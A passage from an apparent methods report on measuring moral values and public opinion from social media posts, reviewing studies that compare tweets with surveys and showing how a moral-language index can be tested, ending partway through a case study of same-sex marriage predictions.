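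Matsuo, Du and Sasahara (2021), in *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, compared the tweets of 304 Japanese Twitter users with their questionnaire answers. They used people's values to predict their moral words, rather than the reverse, and counted those words with a Japanese version of the dictionary. The five values together explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in the use of each type of moral word. A shortage of text does not account for these low figures, because the study had about 4,100 tweets per person.

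Use of a particular type of moral word was often linked to values other than the one it expresses. People more concerned about fairness used more moral words of all five types, including loyalty and authority words. People more concerned about authority used fewer of all five, after adjustment for their other values. Concern for loyalty made no difference to the use of loyalty words. In the Facebook data, the strongest simple correlation between a concern and its matching words was 0.004, for purity.

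One likely reason is that people who used many moral words of one type tended to use many of the other types too, with a correlation of 0.81 between loyalty and authority words. The counts may mostly have measured how much each person discussed public affairs. "Discrimination" was the most common negative fairness word and "defiant" the most common negative authority word, and people arguing for equal rights might well use both. With only 304 participants and values that overlap heavily, the details could change in a larger sample, but an analyst still can't assume that a link measured in one country holds in another.

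### Tweets and survey answers from the same people

Attitudes might be easier to infer than values, because people often state them outright. Researchers who classify posts by attitude usually use the term "stance", meaning the position a text expresses for or against something. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) counts 28 distinct uses of the term in 19 studies and recommends tying it to attitudes, which psychologists generally regard as lasting. But a post can express a stance that its writer doesn't hold, or holds only that day.

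*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) examines how often stance and attitude match by comparing people's tweets with their own survey answers on Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. The answers come from a large American survey that ran repeatedly from April 2020 and invited respondents to share their Twitter handles. The table shows how those who shared a handle answered the survey.

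| Issue | Against | Neutral | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Lockdowns | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| Masks | 15% | 18% | 66% |
| Vaccines | 14% | 44% | 43% |

The researchers then drew 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people, choosing roughly equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutrals on each issue. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets without knowing how the writers had answered the survey. Two of them read each tweet, judged whether its writer was for, against or neutral, and recorded how confident they were. A third settled disagreements. For the comparison with the survey, the team dropped tweets for which either reader had no confidence.

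The readers of the tweets almost never identified people who had given neutral survey answers. On vaccines, neutral meant that people said they were only somewhat likely or unlikely to be vaccinated, or neither. They were the largest group of respondents, and probably the one a health agency would most want to reach.

Excluding neutrals, how often readers' judgments matched writers' survey answers depended on which side the tweet seemed to take. When readers judged a writer to be for Trump, or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, the survey answer matched more than 90% of the time. But about 30% of writers who seemed to be for vaccines or masks had given a survey answer against them, and about 25% of those who seemed to be against Trump had said they had voted or would vote for him.

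The 30% figure is specific to this sample, because the researchers chose equal numbers of mask supporters and opponents. If the readers recognised nearly all the supporters, a 30% mismatch implies that they mistook about 43% of the opponents for supporters. In the survey, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one. If the people tweeting had the same mix, only about 9% of apparent supporters would really be opponents, but the readers would still misjudge about 43% of the opponents.

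Joseph and colleagues give three explanations for the mismatches. One is that people's views may have changed between the survey and the tweet, in which case both measures could be right. Most of the survey answers about masks came from May and June 2020, while most of the tweets about masks came from July onwards, when masks had become a partisan issue. Many of the vaccine tweets announced that the writer had just been vaccinated, and some of those people had been reluctant when they took the survey.

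Timing can't fully explain the mismatch between tweets and survey answers, though. The researchers also looked at people who had taken the survey more than once. Over any given interval, two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet did.

A second explanation is that the two methods measure different things. A survey records how people describe their own attitude when a researcher asks, while a labelled tweet records how another person understood what someone chose to express in public. People tend to tweet about an issue during an event, such as an election or a vaccination drive, and often after they have made up their minds. The mismatches also leaned consistently towards liberal positions, which might reflect what people felt able to post on a platform that was left-leaning at the time.

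The third is error in both the readers' judgments and the survey data. Readers struggled most with lockdowns. In 61% of the lockdown tweets, neither reader was very confident, and their agreement on those tweets was poor. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom still supported lockdowns. The survey counted anyone who admitted to ignoring the advice on masks as an opponent, even if they thought masks worked. Some respondents may also have given a handle that wasn't theirs.

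Joseph and colleagues conclude that surveys and tweets complement each other and that neither is the true measure. Surveys can follow people while they are still making up their minds, and tweets show what the most vocal people are saying at a given moment.

This study tested stance, and nobody labelled the tweets for care, fairness or any other moral foundation, so the results don't give an error rate for a moral index. Judging stance is probably easier, because the readers were asking directly whether each writer was for or against something, whereas an analyst with a moral score still has to work out which side the moral language was on.

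### Why moral language and attitudes diverge

Opposing sides often appeal to the same moral foundation, as both did in the shelter debate. Suppose that half of the residents posting moral messages support the shelter, and that 60% of the supporters and 50% of the opponents appeal to care. Knowing that a resident appealed to care raises the chance that they support the shelter from 50% to only about 55%. An appeal to care would be strong evidence of a resident's position only if one side made it far more often than the other.

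Researchers disagree about how much liberals and conservatives differ in their moral vocabulary. The work that produced the original Moral Foundations Dictionary found different moral vocabularies in the sermons of liberal and conservative preachers. Matsuo and colleagues describe a later replication that found only small differences, and only in religious settings. But an analysis of 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 Americans found that liberals mentioned fairness more, while conservatives mentioned loyalty, authority and purity more. Such differences can be clear across millions of tweets and still be too small to tell whether a particular person is liberal or conservative.

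Moral language is also rare in ordinary posts. In 2023, psychologists used a trained classifier on 111,886 Facebook updates, from largely the same pool of volunteers that Kennedy and colleagues used, and found moral language in only 2.2% of them. At that rate, a person with 40 updates would have about one moral post, which is very little evidence about their values. The same team found moral content in 4.7% of recorded snippets of everyday conversation, although people estimated that about a fifth of their talk touched on morality.

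Posts on a public controversy contain more moral language, but many still take no side. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) classified 798 Reddit posts about building data centres and found that about 31% were against it, 12% were in favour and 57% took no stance. An analyst who dropped the posts without a stance would report that 72% of the rest were opposed, while one who counted them as neutral would report a largely undecided community. Both would be guessing what the people who took no stance think, since someone who asks when construction starts may have a firm opinion about it.

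#### Silence

Most people leave no post to interpret. Of the 15,160 people who gave valid Twitter handles in the survey used by Joseph and colleagues, only 52.4% had ever posted a tweet. About 22% had tweeted about Trump and the election, 12% about masks and 9% about vaccines. These people had volunteered their handles, so these shares would be lower among all adults.

Silence is hard to interpret because people have different reasons for it. A resident who never mentions the shelter may be indifferent or undecided, or may hold a strong view but not want to argue with the neighbours. In the last case, the index misses an attitude it is meant to detect, and it misses more of them from whichever side feels less welcome.

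When people haven't posted about an issue, their posts on other subjects can give some indication of their views. In *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024) gave language models posts that were not about a given issue and asked them to predict the writer's stance on it. The models had some success, but their accuracy varied considerably with the issue, the method and the number of posts. Signs of the writer's moral values seemed to be among the useful clues. These results fit the Facebook finding that all of a person's language reveals more than the moral words alone. The method can't be used for people who don't post at all, and a council that used it would be estimating the opinions of residents who had chosen not to share them.

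#### The audience

People who post may write differently depending on who will read it. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* (Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel, 2025) examines Reddit comments from 2006 to 2022 by about 672,000 left-leaning and 430,000 right-leaning users. All had commented both in forums dominated by their own side and in nonpolitical forums with mixed membership, such as r/Music and r/Parenting.

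The researchers trained a separate language model on each group's comments in each setting. The models place words close together if people use them in similar contexts, so the researchers could score every word on two scales, one from left-wing to right-wing and one from immoral to moral. They then measured how strongly the two scores correlated. A strong correlation means that the group tends to speak of its own side in moral terms and of the other side in immoral ones.

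Among right-leaning users, the correlation was 0.40 in their own side's forums but only 0.12 in mixed ones. Among left-leaning users, its strength was almost the same in both settings, at 0.24 and 0.25. The right-leaning figure was highest in openly political forums, at 0.43. In forums such as r/Hunting, which lean right but aren't about politics, it was 0.23, close to the figures for the left.

An analyst who built an index from mixed forums would conclude that the left moralizes politics more than the right, and one who used partisan forums would conclude the opposite, even if users' beliefs were the same in both settings. Mamakos and colleagues suggest that right-leaning users may censor themselves in mixed company, but the data can't show this. These users may instead be more inclined to follow a forum's rules about staying on topic. The study also pooled each group's comments, so different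 members of the group may have written most of the comments in each setting. Dolan (2025) notes in *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* that the study also assumes that the forums people use reflect their politics.

The correlation measures how people connect party and morality, not how much moral language they post. But an index of moral language is likely to have the same weakness, because people can tone down their moral language for an audience as easily as their partisanship.

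#### Outrage in the eye of the reader

Readers can also misjudge how strongly a writer feels. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues contacted people who had just posted political tweets and asked how outraged they had felt. They then asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the tweets. On average, the readers saw more outrage than the writers had reported. The error was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

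In further experiments, people viewed a feed full of tweets whose outrage readers had overestimated. These people judged the whole network to be more outraged, and its members to be more extreme and more hostile to the other side. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, but still reproduced all the reported effects after correcting it.

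Readers may not be responsible for the whole gap, because some writers may exaggerate their anger for effect or play it down when a researcher asks. In comments carried by the news platform Nordot, Brady said early data suggested that exaggeration could not fully explain the gap, but that the study was not designed to separate writers' motives from readers' bias.

If all the annotators see more anger in a post than its writer felt, a classifier that matches their labels will score well but still overstate the writer's anger. The study measured outrage rather than moral foundations, so the size of the error may differ for other labels. Analysts should still be wary of treating the intensity of moral language as a measure of moral conviction.

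### What can still be inferred about groups

A weak link between words and values in individuals can still be useful for groups, because individual differences partly cancel out in an average. Suppose a person's moral score is

*s* = *u* + *kv* + *e*,

where *v* is how strongly the person holds the value, *k* is the strength of the link, *e* is everything particular to that person, and *u* is a baseline that everyone in the group shares. Averaging over a large group makes the *e* terms shrink towards zero. The group's average score then depends on its average value and on *u*.

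If two towns each have 1,000 people posting and their average concern for purity differs by half a standard deviation, the correlation of 0.32 for purity implies that their average scores should differ by about 0.16 standard deviations. The standard error of that difference is only about 0.045, so an analyst would almost always rank the towns correctly. An analyst who used the same scores to guess which of two individuals cared more about purity would be right only 60% of the time.

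Averaging does not reduce *u*, however. If one town is arguing about a building beside a churchyard, everybody there may use more purity words, whatever they value. A shared increase of 0.16 standard deviations would be enough to hide the real difference between the towns or to double it. Anything else that pushes a whole group's scores in one direction, such as a hostile audience or readers who all overestimate anger, can have the same effect.

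The mask results illustrate this for attitudes. If half of a group supports masks and readers mistake 43% of opponents for supporters, about 72% of the group will appear to be in favour. That estimate is far too high, but the trend may still be informative. As long as the 43% stays the same, each real change of 10 points in support will appear as a change of about 6 points in the same direction. If the 43% falls to 33% because opponents have become more willing to speak up, apparent support will drop by 5 points even though nobody has changed their mind.

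Comparisons between groups or periods are therefore safest when the people posting, the platform, the audience and the topic stay much the same. The mix of people is the hardest of these to hold constant. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on American Twitter during the 2020 election year. Divisive events also drew in users who had not previously been inclined to hostility.

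Following a fixed set of accounts removes some of this problem. If the officer compares what the same 500 residents wrote before and after a hearing, newcomers can't produce the change, and the imbalance between those who post and those who don't affects the trend less. It can still have some effect, because panel members can stop posting or become more outspoken. Comparing groups also requires the link between words and values to be the same in each group. The contrast between the Facebook and Japanese results makes this doubtful across countries, and it needs checking even between two towns with different religious or political traditions.

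Joseph and colleagues think Twitter may be most useful for studying opinion at the level between the individual and the whole public. It could show how views shift collectively among people who have already made up their minds. They consider it a poor place to look for an individual changing their mind, because people seem to keep their doubts to themselves until they have resolved them.

Under good conditions, the officer could reasonably conclude that objections about sacred ground have become more common among residents who post about the shelter, because posts directly record the arguments people make. To conclude that opposition has grown among those residents, the officer would need evidence that the link between their posts and their attitudes has held steady. Extending that conclusion to the whole town would also require evidence about residents who don't post about it.

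These group results don't justify conclusions about any one person. If one district's posts contain more loyalty language than another's, the officer still doesn't know whether the woman who wrote "We look after our own" values loyalty more than her neighbour does, or whether she wants the shelter built. The officer would have to ask her. If the council surveyed a few hundred residents who post and, with their consent, matched their answers to their posts, it could also estimate for itself how closely words and attitudes are linked.

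## Testing a moral index against surveys

Matching residents' posts to their survey answers tests a moral index only on people who post. The index is meant to describe the whole town, so testing it also requires repeated surveys of the town. Researchers usually plot the index beside the survey results and report how strongly the two correlate, but a high correlation is easy to get.

### Two lines that rise together

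Suppose the council surveys residents monthly for nine months and compares support for the shelter with the share of posts that contain care language. The figures are invented percentages.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with care language | 20 | 24 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 30 | 29 | 33 | 32 |
| Support in the survey | 40 | 43 | 46 | 45 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 49 | 48 |

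The monthly changes in the index and in support are unrelated, even though the correlation between the two rows is 0.85 and the index would seem to track support on a chart. The index rose by 4 points in four of the months and fell by 1 point in the other four. Support rose by an average of 1 point in both groups of months, so the officer could not have used the index to tell whether support had just gone up or down.

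The index and the survey figures correlate because both rose over the nine months, which can happen even when two series are unrelated. Care language may have spread because a charity was campaigning, while support may have grown because rents were rising. A straight line fitted to the survey figures, without using any posts, has an average error of 1.2 points, slightly lower than the index's 1.3.

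Smoothing makes the problem worse. Replacing both rows with three-month averages raises the correlation to 0.98 without adding any information.

It is more revealing to compare changes:

change in support = *a* + *b* × change in index.

In this example *b* is zero, and *a* is 1 point a month, which is simply the trend.

### What happened to the "jobs" tweets

The best-known comparison of posts with surveys, *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010), looked very promising. It used tweets from 2008 and 2009 that contained the word "jobs". The daily measure was the number of tweets with a positive word divided by the number with a negative word. After smoothing, this ratio had a correlation of up to 0.79 with Gallup's daily measure of economic confidence. Its highest correlation with the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment was 0.64, when the tweets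 came 50 days before the survey.

Some of their other results were less encouraging. When they searched for "job" instead of "jobs", the correlation with Gallup's measure fell to 0.10. In the 2008 election, sentiment in tweets about Barack Obama had almost no correlation with his support in the polls. The number of tweets mentioning his opponent, John McCain, correlated much more strongly with support for Obama, at 0.74. The researchers suggest that people mentioned both candidates more when there was election news, and that most of the news that year was good for Obama.

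They also ran a harder test, using only earlier data to forecast Gallup's figure a month ahead. Forecasts from tweets had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual results, compared with 0.804 for forecasts from the latest poll and 0.810 for forecasts from both. The tweets therefore added very little to what Gallup had already published. The tweets also did not show a temporary rise in confidence in August and September 2008, the kind of change that an index would be most useful for detecting.

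The link looked much weaker when researchers added later years. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*. They first reproduced the original result, finding a correlation of 0.65 with the Michigan index. They then sorted the tweets by subject, expecting those about the economy to track the survey best. The correlation was 0.17 for news and politics and −0.23 for tweets about people's own jobs, but 0.71 for job advertisements.

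Advertisements might track confidence because they reflect how many jobs are available. But the result depended heavily on the formula. When Conrad and colleagues subtracted the number of negative tweets from the number of positive ones and divided by the total, the correlation changed to −0.24 for advertisements and fell from 0.65 to 0.00 for all tweets.

The correlation also rose and fell from year to year rather than declining steadily. Under the original settings, it was 0.21 in 2008, 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010, 0.54 in 2011 and 0.02 in 2012. In the original two years, the daily and weekly figures moved in the same direction as the survey only about half the time. The researchers, some of whom had published earlier work supporting the link, concluded that they had no evidence the link was more than chance. They studied one search word and one survey, so other posts might still track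 other opinions, but a strong correlation that disappears when the formula changes is poor evidence of that.

An index can also perform well on a demanding test and later become inaccurate. In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014) counted phrases such as "lost my job" to track new claims for unemployment insurance. Their index predicted 15–20% of the variance in the consensus forecast's errors, so it contained information that professional forecasters had missed. According to Conrad and colleagues, the index tracked claims closely from 2011 until mid-2014, then diverged from them and was still inaccurate when they wrote.

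Some results are more favourable. Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016) reported in *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* that suitably filtered sentiment predicted Obama's approval rating three months ahead. Such a long lead needs an explanation, however. Conrad and colleagues found that their correlations were strongest when tweets came about 100 days before the survey. They took this as a warning sign because they would expect Twitter users to be ahead of the public by days at most.

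### Sentiment, stance and the survey question

Sentiment measures whether wording is positive or negative, which may have little to do with whether the writer supports a policy. In *The General Social Media Archive*, Wells, Page and colleagues (2023) scored the sentiment of tweets from January 2019 to February 2022 with VADER, a tool that uses a word list and rules. They compared the ratio of positive to negative tweets with the ratio of favourable to unfavourable answers in the 2018 and 2021 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults by the research organization NORC.

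The surveys and tweets roughly agreed on marijuana, abortion and gay marriage, but not on gun control, taxation or climate change. The gap was widest for gun control. Survey respondents strongly favoured gun permits, but the tweets were strongly negative, possibly because many people were angry about the lack of gun control. Wells and colleagues point out that VADER would give a positive score both to a tweet from someone proud of the right to bear arms and to one from someone happy about new restrictions.

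Even the three agreements are weak evidence. Two survey dates give only one change to predict for each issue, and an unrelated series would get its direction right about half the time. The survey questions were also narrower than the search terms. The taxation question, for example, asked about reducing income differences by taxing the rich or helping the poor, while the search collected tweets about taxation in general.

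Researchers who score stance avoid part of this problem. *After Sandy Hook Elementary* (2016) sorted about 430,000 tweets into those favouring gun control and those favouring gun rights, compared each state's share with state polls, and found a correlation of 0.51. *Exploring vaccine hesitancy in digital public discourse* (Ayaz, Celik and colleagues, 2024) found a similar correlation, 0.53, between the stance of a state's vaccine tweets and its vaccination rate at the end of 2021.

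Both results suggest that posts contain some information about the wider public, but differences between states are easier to detect than changes over time. A state's past election results might predict its views on guns or vaccines at least as well as tweets do. Ayaz and colleagues also warn that a change in the average stance may reflect a change in who is tweeting.

Newer language models should be better than VADER at recognizing that an angry tweet about a shooting supports gun control. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) reviews how such models have improved the analysis of complex opinions and unfamiliar topics. But classifying posts more accurately doesn't make the people who write them more representative of the public. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) tested 15 language models on predicting how opinions divide. It used social media instead of surveys because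 surveys remove the context in which people form opinions. Because the test uses only social media, a model could do well on it and still misjudge the public as a whole.

These comparisons used sentiment, stance or counts of job-related phrases, not moral scores. They show how easily this kind of test can mislead, but they can't establish how well a moral index would do. Few studies have tested moral scores directly. One concerns decisions on same-sex marriage, and another, described below, concerns violence at protests.

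### A test that a builder could run

Suppose a regional agency surveys 1,000 residents every month about shelters and wants to know whether it could get the same results sooner from a moral index. A fair test would have six steps.

1. Before looking at any results, fix the survey question, the area and the period, as well as the search words, classifier, formula and smoothing.
2. Use the first two years of surveys to estimate how the index relates to support, and set the third year aside.
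3. Forecast each survey in the third year, using only posts and surveys that were available before its interviews began.
4. Forecast the same surveys with simple rivals: the last survey, the trend in past surveys, the number of posts and plain sentiment.
5. Report the average error of each method in percentage points, and give a separate figure for months when support moved sharply.
6. Repeat the test with posts on unrelated topics.

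The first step requires fixing many choices besides the model and prompt. In *Assessing the relationship between survey data and Twitter data*, Breuer, Bensmann and colleagues (2021) compared sentiment about immigration in tweets with nine surveys each from Britain and Germany. They could average the tweets over any period from the survey day alone to the whole preceding year, and they had separate series for positive, negative and average sentiment. That allows 1,098 versions of the index for each country, and the time window affected the strength of the correlation.

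For the third step, the agency should keep the index figures it calculated at the time, because an archive will lack the posts that moderators have since removed.

Reporting errors in percentage points reveals constant bias, which correlation does not measure. An index that always puts support 20 points too high can correlate perfectly with the survey but would mislead anyone who needs to know whether a majority is in favour.

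The table gives invented results for the third year. In three of the 12 months, support moved by at least 5 points, which is more than sampling error alone would usually produce between two surveys of this size.

| Forecast | Average error, all 12 months | Nine quiet months | Three months of sharp change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last survey | 2.9 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Trend in past surveys | 3.1 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
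| Last survey and number of posts | 2.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Last survey and plain sentiment | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Last survey and moral index | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

The index does not reduce the error in quiet months, when there is little real change to detect. Two random surveys of 1,000 people differ by about 1.8 points on average even if nobody has changed their mind. The index helps only when support moves sharply, reducing the error by a third. This would be a good result, but it is based on three months, so the agency should wait for more turning points before relying on it.

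The sixth step uses placebo topics, which should have no connection with the survey question. *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media* (Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2021) compared tweets about Donald Trump with his approval rating, then repeated the analysis with tweets assumed to be unrelated to it. This showed that the original link was weaker than it had seemed. For the shelter index, the agency could score posts about football, gardening and a dozen other subjects. If moral language about football predicts support for shelters as well as moral language about shelters does, the index probably reflects a shared trend or a change in who posts.

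An agency that wants to use the index in towns without surveys must also test it in surveyed towns left out of the calibration, because the index may work only in the towns used to calibrate it. The agency could estimate the link between the index and surveyed support in nine towns, forecast support in a tenth, and repeat this until each town has been left out once.

### Moral tweets and violence in Baltimore

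Researchers can also test moral scores against what people do. In *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*, Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018) studied the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who was fatally injured in police custody in Baltimore. They collected 18 million tweets on any topic from cities that had related protests. They then used a neural network trained on 4,800 hand-labelled tweets to classify each collected tweet as moral or not.

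The data covered 27 days: 12 without protests, 11 with peaceful protests and 4 with violent ones. Days with violent protests had 1.88 times as many moral tweets as days without protests, while days with peaceful protests had no clear increase. The total number of tweets rose by only 7–8% on both kinds of protest day, so overall Twitter activity does not explain the difference.

People may have been condemning violence that had already happened, so the researchers also examined the order of events hour by hour. They had no hourly record of violence, so they used arrests in Baltimore instead. After allowing for earlier arrests, they found that when the number of moral tweets over four hours was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), the expected number of arrests in the next hour was 27% higher. At the average rate of about three arrests an hour, that is less than one extra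 arrest.

This is a better test than a simple correlation because it shows whether moral tweets improve predictions based on past arrests alone. But arrests also predicted later moral tweets. Arrests can come well after violence, or without it, so some of the tweets that "predicted" arrests may have been reactions to violence that had already happened. The hourly analysis also used the number of moral tweets rather than their share of all tweets, so busy hours on Twitter could explain part of the link.

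The study includes only four violent days in one city, so it can't show how often a warning system would give false alarms. Mooijman and colleagues call the results suggestive, but also propose that policymakers could use social media to track and predict violence. To support that proposal, researchers would have to fix the model in advance and test it on other protests, including many that stayed peaceful.

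They also ran three online experiments on attitudes to violence against far-right protesters. In the two that tested the effect of agreement, people who saw the issue as moral were more accepting of violence only if the researchers had told them most Americans shared their values. A surge of moral tweets might therefore matter partly because it makes people think others agree with them. If so, moral tweets could help predict unrest, which can start with a small group, but they would not measure what most residents think.

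### Other evidence that an index needs

An index can make good forecasts without measuring morality. A purity-language index, for example, might predict opposition to the shelter only because it counts every post that mentions the churchyard. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn against naming a convenient text score after a social concept without checking that it measures the concept. They write mainly about embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, but the kinds of evidence they describe also apply to moral scores. The table adapts them to the purity index.

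| Evidence | What it means | A check for the purity index |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Small changes in method give similar scores | Score the same posts with a reworded prompt |
| Convergent validity | The score agrees with an independent measure of the same thing | Ask the writers whether the site's sanctity was part of their objection |
| Discriminant validity | The score isn't just a measure of topic, style or length | Test how well mentions of the churchyard alone predict the score |
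| Incremental validity | The score adds something to those simpler features | Add the score to a prediction that already uses topic and length |
| Known-groups validity | The score separates texts that clearly differ | Compare sermons about sacred places with posts about parking |
| Predictive validity | The score predicts an outside outcome | Forecast the next survey or the number of formal objections |

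They add that the score should not predict a placebo outcome. For example, if the purity index predicts complaints about late buses, something other than concern for purity is affecting the index.

In a worked example, Li and colleagues scored short comments for gratitude. Topic alone explained about 78% of the variation in the scores, but adding the score to topic and style still improved the prediction of human labels slightly, raising AUC from 0.966 to 0.983. A score that overlaps heavily with topic can therefore still add information. Amjadi and John's loyalty scores for tweets about the war in Ukraine need the same check against topic and style.

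Li and colleagues also audited 17 papers that measure social concepts in text. Only one fully met their standard for agreement with an independent measure, and only one for predicting an outside outcome. None fully ruled out that its measure was tracking topic, style or other irrelevant features.

One of the 17 was the paper that introduced the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. The audit gave it full marks for its basis in theory, its annotator training and its reporting of agreement, but found no comparison with an independent measure of moral values and no test against an outside outcome. The corpus was designed for training classifiers, so these missing checks are less a flaw in the original work than a task for anyone who builds an index with it. The Facebook study that compared people's posts with their questionnaire answers did part of this work and found weak links between the two.

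The audit is limited to what the papers reported, and its labels of "yes", "partial" and "no" leave out a lot of variation. Li and colleagues recommend that future audits use independent second raters. They haven't carried out their full procedure on a new dataset, so it's still unclear what resources it requires.

### Alone, beside surveys or not at all

An index should replace surveys only if, without help from a recent survey, its error is about as small as that of a survey the agency could afford. If opinion is evenly divided, a random survey of 400 people misses the true figure by about 2 points on average because of sampling error. The index would have to come close to that for several years, including at turning points and in towns that the agency had not used for calibration. It would also have to beat the simple rivals and do much better than the placebo topics. None of the studies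 described here shows a moral index meeting this standard. Even an index that met it would need occasional surveys, because an index can stop working, as the job-loss index did after about three years.

Using an index alongside surveys requires much less. If it reliably reduces the error of the last survey, as in the invented results, the agency can use it to update its estimate until the next survey arrives. If it detects sharp changes but gets their size wrong, the agency can use it to decide when to commission an extra survey. The agency can also base that survey's questions on the arguments in the posts, even if the index doesn't predict support, as long as it has checked that the classifier identifies those arguments correctly.

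The agency should not use the index as evidence of attitudes if the last survey alone does as well, if the index's link to survey results changes sign from one period to the next, or if placebo topics perform equally well. It could still publish the index as a description of what people post. An agency with no surveys to test against should treat its index the same way, because it cannot tell whether the index works.

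## A published case: tweets and same-sex marriage decisions

Between 2011 and mid-2014, legislatures, courts and voters in American states made dozens of decisions about same-sex marriage. Zhang and Counts (2015), in *Modeling Ideology and Predicting Policy Change with Social Media*, tried to predict these decisions from tweets, partly by counting moral words. They reported more accurate predictions than those from opinion polls, a result that needs to be checked closely.

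### How the model worked

The two researchers had access to every public tweet and searched for 73 words and phrases. They kept 1.84 million tweets that they could place in a state from the location in the user's profile. They left out retweets and also tweets with links, many of which only reported news. Crowd workers read a sample of 1,000 and judged that 87.8% were about same-sex marriage. The number of tweets from each state closely followed its population, although a few rural states, such as Wyoming, had very little data.

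They then calculated 17 measures for each state. Five were counts of words from the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, one for each foundation. The others covered religious words, emotion, certainty, openness to experience, and how many people were posting and how often. From each state's figure they subtracted the figure for all other states. This was sensible because the effect of a national event that changed how everyone wrote would largely cancel out.

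For each measure, the model used two features, the average over the week before a decision and the average daily change over the two months before it. That made 34 features for predicting 46 decisions, of which 28 passed and 18 failed. The researchers divided the decisions into five groups and predicted each group with a classifier trained on the other four. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the results.

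The table gives the accuracy of their best classifier and its rivals. The margins of error come from the standard formula for a percentage.

| Method | Decisions covered | Accuracy | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "pass" | 46 | 61% | – |
| Majority view in the state's latest poll | about 38 | 70% | ±15 |
| Tweets from the state | 46 | 80% | ±12 |
| Tweets from the state and from other states, weighted by distance | 46 | 87% | ±10 |

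### Moral words and state politics

To check their measures, Zhang and Counts compared each state's language with Gallup's figures on how many of its residents were liberal or conservative. Fairness words were more common in liberal states, with a correlation of 0.59. Purity and authority words were more common in conservative ones (−0.56 and −0.55). All three results fit moral foundations theory. Loyalty words had no clear link with ideology.

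The theory associates concern about harm with liberals, but harm words were slightly more common in conservative states (−0.24). When the researchers read the tweets, they found that people often used "protect", "defend" and "destroy" to talk about the institution of marriage. *Gender and Ideology in the Spread of Anti-Abortion Policy* (Zhang and Counts, 2016) reports the same pattern for abortion, where many of the harm words referred to the fetus. An analyst who assumed that more harm language meant a more liberal public would have been wrong on both issues.

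These correlations compare states with one another, so they don't show that moral words can detect a change of opinion within a state.

### What moral words added to the predictions

Zhang and Counts also tested each group of measures separately. In the table, "fit" is a pseudo-R², which measures how closely a logistic regression matches the decisions used to fit it. Accuracy and AUC come from their best classifier.

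| Group | Measures | Fit | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Posts, people posting, posts per person | 0.302 | 67.9% | 0.64 |
| Emotion | Anxiety, anger, swearing | 0.176 | 65.2% | 0.62 |
| Morality | Five moral foundations, religious words | 0.443 | 58.4% | 0.69 |
| Certainty | Certain words, tentative words | 0.044 | 50.5% | 0.45 |
| Personality | Openness | 0.029 | 47.8% | 0.49 |
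| Sentiment | Positive words, negative words | 0.009 | 41.5% | 0.41 |

Moral features had the best fit of any feature group, and in a talk about the study the researchers called them "really helpful" for that reason. But predictions based on moral features alone were correct for about one fewer decision than always guessing "pass".

Part of the explanation is that adding features to a regression can improve its fit even if the features are useless. Morality had 12 features, twice as many as engagement or emotion. With 46 decisions, 12 columns of random numbers would score about 0.2 on average by a common formula for pseudo-R². Morality's 0.443 is well above that, so moral language probably did differ between decisions that passed and those that failed.

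Moral features also had the highest AUC of any group, ranking a passing decision above a failing one about 69% of the time. With so few decisions, however, the margin of error on that figure is about 15 points, so the lead over engagement could easily be due to chance.

In the full model, fairness words were the second most important measure in the final week, after anxiety, and the change in harm words was the most important trend. The researchers didn't report the full model's accuracy without moral words, so it's unclear how much they added to the 80%.

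The study also omits a more basic comparison, with a model that uses only how liberal each state is. When the researchers grouped states by the language of their tweets, 12 of the 14 states in the most liberal group had legalized same-sex marriage by mid-2014, and none in the most conservative group had. Gallup's ideology figures alone might therefore have predicted many of the decisions.

Mejova, An and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for state gun laws in *Modeling Political Activism around Gun Debate via Social Media* (2022). Twitter features explained 33% of the variation in how permissive the laws were, and demographic features explained 49%. A model with all the feature groups explained 65.8%, and removing the Twitter features lowered that only to 63.8%. Removing any other single group also made little difference, because the groups overlapped. Tweets can therefore look informative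 but add little to what an analyst could find in public records.

### How far to trust the 80%

By the simple formula, 80% accuracy on 46 decisions has a margin of error that extends from about 68% to 92%. This range excludes the 61% from always guessing "pass" but includes the polls' 70%. The true uncertainty is probably larger. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found that errors in brain-imaging studies with about 100 samples were typically around 10 points, compared with the 7 that the simple formula gives. Repeating the splits 50 times doesn't solve this, because each repeat uses the same 46 decisions.

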